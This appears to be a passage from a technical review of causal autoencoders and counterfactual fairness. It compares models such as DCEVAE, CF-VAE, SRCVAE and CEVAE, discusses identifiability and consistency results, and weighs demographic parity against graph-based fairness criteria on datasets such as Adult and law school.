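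| FairTrade | a role for every feature, and a list of unfair paths | none intended, but no penalty prevents it | the latent variable, base variables and information from fair paths | equal prediction rates across groups | no |
| DCEVAE | a list of the features the attribute causes | u_r, which may correlate with the attribute | the attribute and all features, after training on generated data | effect of the attribute in generated data | only for rival GANs |
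| CF-VAE | concepts and the arrows between them | Z_a | Z′ only | change in predictions after flipping the recorded attribute | no, though one version had no arrows |
| SRCVAE | a list of the features the attribute causes | z, which stands in for the attribute | all features, with a penalty for depending on z | demographic parity and equalized odds, using the real attribute | yes, in eight ways |

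The published experiments do not rank FairTrade, DCEVAE, CF-VAE and SRCVAE, because none of the papers that introduced them tests its model against any of the other three. Xu and colleagues left autoencoders that generate counterfactual data or estimate effects out of their comparison because those models have a different purpose. But an organisation that wants fair predictions could use any of the four.

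Only the Fair Causal VAE and SRCVAE papers vary their own models' graphs, and both use fairness measures that can be calculated without assuming the model's graph is correct. The fairness results for the hospital model and DCEVAE depend much more on the graph. Kim and colleagues showed that two GANs do worse with an incomplete graph, but they report no test of moving a feature from one of DCEVAE's two groups to the other.

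### One dataset, different graphs

Three of the models use the Adult data, but their designers disagreed about which attributes are sensitive and what those attributes affect.

| | DCEVAE | SRCVAE | CF-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attributes | sex | sex, hidden during training | sex, race, age and native country |
| Race, age and native country | non-descendants of sex | non-descendants of sex | sensitive |
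| Can age affect education or marital status? | no | yes | yes, but the model tries to remove the effect |
| Fairness figure | effect of sex on the probability of a high income | ratio of women's and men's rates of high-income predictions | share of low-income women whose prediction changes |

Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for everyone over 45 and a low income for everyone else. Under DCEVAE's graph, this classifier is counterfactually fair because changing a person's sex does not change their age. By CF-VAE's standard, it is as unfair as possible because age is itself sensitive and switching it from old to young changes the prediction. SRCVAE's measure depends on the shares of men and women over 45 in the data. If 50% of the men and 40% of the women are over 45, the women's rate of high-income predictions is 80% of the men's, so the classifier just passes the 80% rule.

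CF-VAE's test also seems to invert all four sensitive attributes at once, which can hide unfairness. For example, if a classifier adds 10 points for being male and 10 for being older, inverting both attributes turns an older woman into a younger man with the same score. Changing only her sex would show the 10-point difference.

The main results therefore measure different things. DCEVAE's 0.1831 is an estimate of the effect of sex before any correction, CF-VAE's 3.1% is the share of predictions that changed, and SRCVAE's 83.1% compares two groups. The accuracy figures are also hard to compare. Xu and colleagues dropped capital gains and losses from the data, and they say this is why even their full model falls short of the 85% accuracy others have reported for Adult.

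### Why a good fit does not identify the latent variable

All these models also rely on training to find the right latent variable. An analyst can rule out the reversed test-score equation by assuming that more ability raises the score in both groups, but with two or more features that assumption is no longer enough.

Two different models can produce the same data on grades and study hours, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Each model has two independent latent variables, u₁ and u₂, with standard normal distributions. In the first model, grades equal u₁ and hours equal u₂ for everyone. In the second, this holds only for people with A = 0, while for people with A = 1, grades equal u₂ and hours equal u₁. In both models, the latent variables are independent of A, and higher values always mean higher grades or longer hours.

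If A changes from 0 to 1 for a student whose grades are one standard deviation above average and whose hours are average, the first model leaves both features unchanged. The model with the swap gives the student average grades and hours one standard deviation above average. An independence penalty is zero for both models, so it can't be used to distinguish them. An expert could exclude the swap by stating which latent variable affects which feature, but DCEVAE feeds all the dimensions of u_d to the decoder for all the descendant features.

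The proofs for CEVAE and DCEVAE avoid this difficulty by assuming that training recovers the joint distribution of the latent and recorded variables. In *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, Severi Rissanen and Pekka Marttinen point out that a variational autoencoder cannot, strictly speaking, do this. They therefore ask only whether CEVAE is *consistent*, meaning that its estimate of the treatment effect approaches the correct value as the data grow, even if the latent variable does not match the true hidden confounder.

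### Testing CEVAE where the answer is known

Rissanen and Marttinen began with simulated data in which a normally distributed confounder affects two proxies, a treatment and an outcome, all through linear equations. Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl derived an exact solution for this case in 2014. Rissanen and Marttinen proved that a CEVAE with linear networks and a one-dimensional latent variable finds the correct effect if it has unlimited data and reaches the highest possible ELBO. In their experiments, a larger CEVAE with ten latent dimensions also approached the correct answer, so flexible networks do not always cause failure.

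However, a linear CEVAE with one latent dimension too many sometimes estimated the wrong effect, and its ELBO was indistinguishable from that of a model that estimated the effect correctly. In the wrong solution, one dimension reconstructed the proxies while the treatment and outcome also relied on the other, so the model missed part of the link between them. The larger CEVAE avoided this because training tends to leave surplus dimensions unused (*posterior collapse*). When Rissanen and Marttinen prevented the collapse in a linear model with ten dimensions, its estimates became systematically wrong.

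This matters for the fairness models because their designers usually want to prevent collapse. The hospital model and SRCVAE both replace the KL term of the ELBO, and the hospital model does so to keep the latent variable informative. Rissanen and Marttinen tested neither model, but their result suggests that a latent variable carrying more information is not necessarily more accurate.

They then changed the simulated data in ways that real data might differ:

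- **A yes-or-no confounder.** CEVAE assumes a normal distribution, and its estimates did not converge to the correct effect however much data it had. An exact method did converge. A CEVAE with a binary latent variable could also succeed, though it sometimes got stuck on a poor solution.
- **An irrelevant noisy proxy.** A one-dimensional latent variable failed, evidently because it stored the noise. With two dimensions, the model found the correct effect.
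- **Nearly duplicate proxies.** CEVAE ignored the hidden confounder and adjusted for the proxies directly.

In the last failure, the latent variable stores the proxies, including their errors, instead of the confounder behind them, which is the mistake CEVAE was meant to avoid. Duplicated columns cause this because a model that can reconstruct one column can reconstruct its copy with no further information, so reconstructing the proxies counts double in the ELBO.

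Halving the weight on the proxies corrected the estimate in this simulation. Reducing it further made the estimate wrong again, and with a weight near zero the model did not adjust for confounding. With real data, nobody would know which weight to choose. Rissanen and Marttinen also tried data modelled on the Infant Health and Development Program, with one real feature as the hidden confounder. CEVAE again adjusted for the proxies directly, and no single weight gave consistently correct results. When the proxies were images of handwritten digits, a weight of 0.05 gave almost exactly the right effect, but weights of 0.1 and 0.01 did not. CEVAE was also inconsistent on the twins data from its original paper.

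Helwegen and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that an approach like CEVAE offers limited guarantees of finding the true effects, but they accepted this because exact methods cannot handle so many features. They also thought the method suited the Dutch data, which combined municipal, police, tax and debt records. But records from so many registers may overlap, and Rissanen and Marttinen's experiments suggest that overlapping columns can make the latent variable track the confounder less closely.

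The study covers only CEVAE and is mostly experimental, so it does not show that every causal autoencoder fails. It also concerns the average effects of a treatment, whereas the fairness models need counterfactuals for individuals. Even with unlimited data and a correct average effect, several different counterfactuals remain possible for the same person.

### What would make a counterfactual identifiable

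For a single continuous feature, a strong assumption is enough to determine a person's counterfactual value. If the feature depends only on A and one background variable independent of A, and always increases with that variable, a person's percentile within their group stays the same when A changes. The person who scored 55 with A = 0 is at the 69th percentile of that group, so their score with A = 1 would be 65, the 69th percentile of the other group.

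Silva points out that any continuous distribution of scores can be written as a function of a background variable that gives each person's rank. The formula therefore fits any such data, so its fit is not evidence that rank is a real cause that would stay the same in another world. No experiment can check whether it is, just as none can check the correlation ρ between a person's scores in the two worlds.

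Silva recommends more work on *partial identification*, which calculates a range of answers instead of a single one. Suppose an expert is willing to say only that ρ is at least 0.5. The person who scored 55 would then have had a 61% to 100% chance of reaching the college's threshold of 60 with A = 1. That range is wide, but it shows uncertainty that an autoencoder's single counterfactual leaves out, and a college could still conclude that the person would more likely than not have been admitted.

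### What each kind of test can reveal

This example shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose again that the two groups are equally large, that ability K has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the score is X = 50 + 10A + K. One college admits everyone with a score of at least 60. Another uses the same cutoff after subtracting 10 points from the scores of people with A = 1. The last row of the table uses the reversed equation, in which the score is 60 − K for people with A = 1.

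| Test | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Flip A but keep the score: decisions that change | 0% | 23.9% |
| Admission rates for A = 0 and A = 1 | 15.9% and 50.0% | 15.9% and 15.9% |
| True counterfactuals, original equation: decisions that change | 34.1% | 0% |
| True counterfactuals, reversed equation: decisions that change | 65.9% | 31.7% |

The raw score compares well on the test that flips the recorded attribute, although about a third of applicants would get a different decision from it if their group had really been different. As with CF-VAE, the test detects only direct use of the attribute.

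**Comparing group rates** reveals the problem with the raw score. It requires no causal graph, and outsiders can repeat it if they have the predictions and group labels. But the adjusted score gets the same perfect result under both equations, even though 31.7% of decisions would change under the reversed equation.

**Simulated ground truth** is the only one of these tests that can check individual counterfactuals, because the researcher knows the equations that generated the data. The results apply only to data that follow those equations, so a good simulation should include the difficulties likely to arise in use. In the Fair Causal VAE simulation, for example, race affected none of the recorded features, so the results don't show how well the model works when it does.

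Rissanen and Marttinen's design is more demanding. They drew the parameters of their basic simulations at random and increased the sample size to see which errors would persist with more data. They also compared whole outcome distributions, because the difference between two estimates can be right when both estimates are wrong. If the true rates are 50% and 30%, a model that returns 60% and 40% still gets the 20-point difference right. The total effect that Kim and colleagues report for DCEVAE has this weakness.

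Grari and colleagues **withheld the real attribute** from the model. This leads to the same group comparison, but it also tests whether the model inferred relevant information about the attribute from other columns. It does not show what else the model removed, or how an individual woman would have fared if she had been a man.

The hospital model and DCEVAE use another method, measuring fairness with counterfactuals that the autoencoder itself generates. A mistake in the autoencoder affects both the correction and the measurement, so the test can miss it. For example, if the decoder ignored the attribute entirely, flipping the attribute would leave the rest of each record unchanged, and any predictor that did not use the attribute directly would appear perfectly fair.

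Researchers can catch some of these failures. Helwegen and colleagues checked whether the models they audited still worked on reconstructed profiles, and abandoned the audit when accuracy fell sharply. That check detects poor reconstruction but not the swapped grades and hours, which a wrong model reconstructs perfectly. Researchers could also train several autoencoders separately and use one to test a predictor built with another. This would reveal some of this disagreement, though all the autoencoders could still share a wrong graph.

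A test can miss discrimination even when it uses true counterfactuals. Silva discusses an example by Plecko and Bareinboim in which an employee's performance is X = −A + U and their salary is Y = A + X + V, where U and V are background variables. The direct effect of A on salary cancels its effect through performance, so Y = U + V. Both groups earn the same on average, and changing A changes nobody's salary, even though one group is paid less for the same performance. Silva objects that counterfactual fairness is a rule for building predictors and was not meant for diagnosing existing salaries. An auditor who wants to find the direct effect needs a path-specific test, which requires a causal graph.

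### Can demographic parity replace the graph?

Rosenblatt and Witter used two theorems to argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity. If they are right, organisations could skip the causal graph and equalise the groups' predictions.

According to one theorem, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity. Its predictions depend on latent variables that have the same distribution in every group, so the predictions do too. This requires the latent variables to be independent of the attribute, as they are in most graphs in this field.

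Kusner and colleagues had discussed the connection in an appendix in 2017, noting that parity need not follow when a person's background variables remain uncertain given the records. Suppose ability has the same distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The test measures it exactly for people with A = 0 but adds random error, also with a standard deviation of 10, for people with A = 1. A college that admits everyone with an estimated ability of at least 10 then accepts 15.9% of the people with A = 0 but only 7.9% of those with A = 1, because uncertain estimates stay closer to the average. An autoencoder's latent variable is usually uncertain too, so unequal measurement can create a gap between groups even if ability itself is independent of A.

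The other theorem is that any predictor satisfying parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. Rosenblatt and Witter prove it by treating the prediction itself as the latent variable. Because the prediction has the same distribution in both groups, it is independent of the attribute. A new predictor that returns this latent variable has an output that does not change when the attribute does.

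Silva rejects the proof because calling a number a latent variable does not make it a cause of anyone's grades. The construction does not show that a person would have received the same prediction in the other group. Silva argues that a critic can instead choose a causal model that fits the data equally well but under which the same predictor is unfair. For example, the adjusted score is unfair under the reversed equation.

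Much of the dispute is about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier result that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed, but say they consider the case where they can choose the model. Their theorem is true in that case, but it offers little protection, because almost any organisation could find a model under which its predictions look fair. Silva's position is stronger for an applicant, who wants to know what would have happened in the actual world.

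### What the law-school experiment adds

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law-school data. One of their benchmarks rescales each prediction ȳ to remove differences between groups:

ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μ_a)/σ_a

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the predictions, and μ_a and σ_a are those of the person's group. The other benchmark matches ranks instead, which works for distributions of any shape. Both benchmarks need each person's race and sex but no causal graph. In the table, a very small p-value is strong evidence that predictions differ between the groups.

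| Method | Error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.881 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Race and sex omitted | 0.933 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Level 2, inferred knowledge | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Level 3, leftovers | 0.908 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rescaling within groups | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Matching ranks | 0.921 | 1.00 |

The benchmarks are more accurate than the Level 2 model and come at least as close to parity. Level 3 is more accurate than either benchmark but clearly fails parity. So on these data the benchmarks do not beat every causal method on both accuracy and parity, although the paper's abstract suggests they do. Rosenblatt and Witter label the model that omits race and sex "Level 1". Silva objects that the real Level 1 also excludes everything race and sex affect, which makes it almost the opposite approach.

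The failure of Level 3 shows that a parity check can expose a bad causal model. If the causal model is right, Level 3's residuals should be independent of race and sex, but the test on the LSAT residuals gave a p-value of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Silva attributes this to a misspecified model rather than to the definition of fairness. In the comparison by Generali Lince and colleagues, a similar check showed that an autoencoder's "ability" still contained information about race. Passing such a check proves much less than failing it, as both equations for the adjusted score show.

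Rosenblatt and Witter also prefer the benchmarks because these methods keep people within each group in the same order as the original predictions, while the causal methods considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. They argue that a stable order makes a system easier to trust. Silva replies that there is no special reason to preserve the original order. The law-school data predict grades so weakly that even an ordinary regression ranks students very differently from their actual first-year grades.

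### When the graph earns its cost

A graph is hardest to justify when it shows only that the attribute affects everything else. Equalising the groups then takes less work, and anyone with the group labels can check the result. Such a graph also leaves ρ undetermined, so it cannot guarantee counterfactual fairness without further assumptions about the equations. The Adult data come close to this case.

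The graph matters more when a useful feature correlates with the attribute but isn't caused by it. If the men in a dataset are older on average than the women, a predictor must offset the effect of age to satisfy parity. Under counterfactual fairness it can use age, but only if the expert is right that neither sex nor age causes the other. The same problem arises if a hidden confounder causes the ten-point gap in test scores.

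A graph can also help an organisation separate fair paths from unfair ones. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without hidden confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the Berkeley case. The gap between men's and women's admission rates therefore violates both criteria, even though it disappears within departments. Only a path-specific criterion allows the choice of department as a legitimate explanation for the gap.
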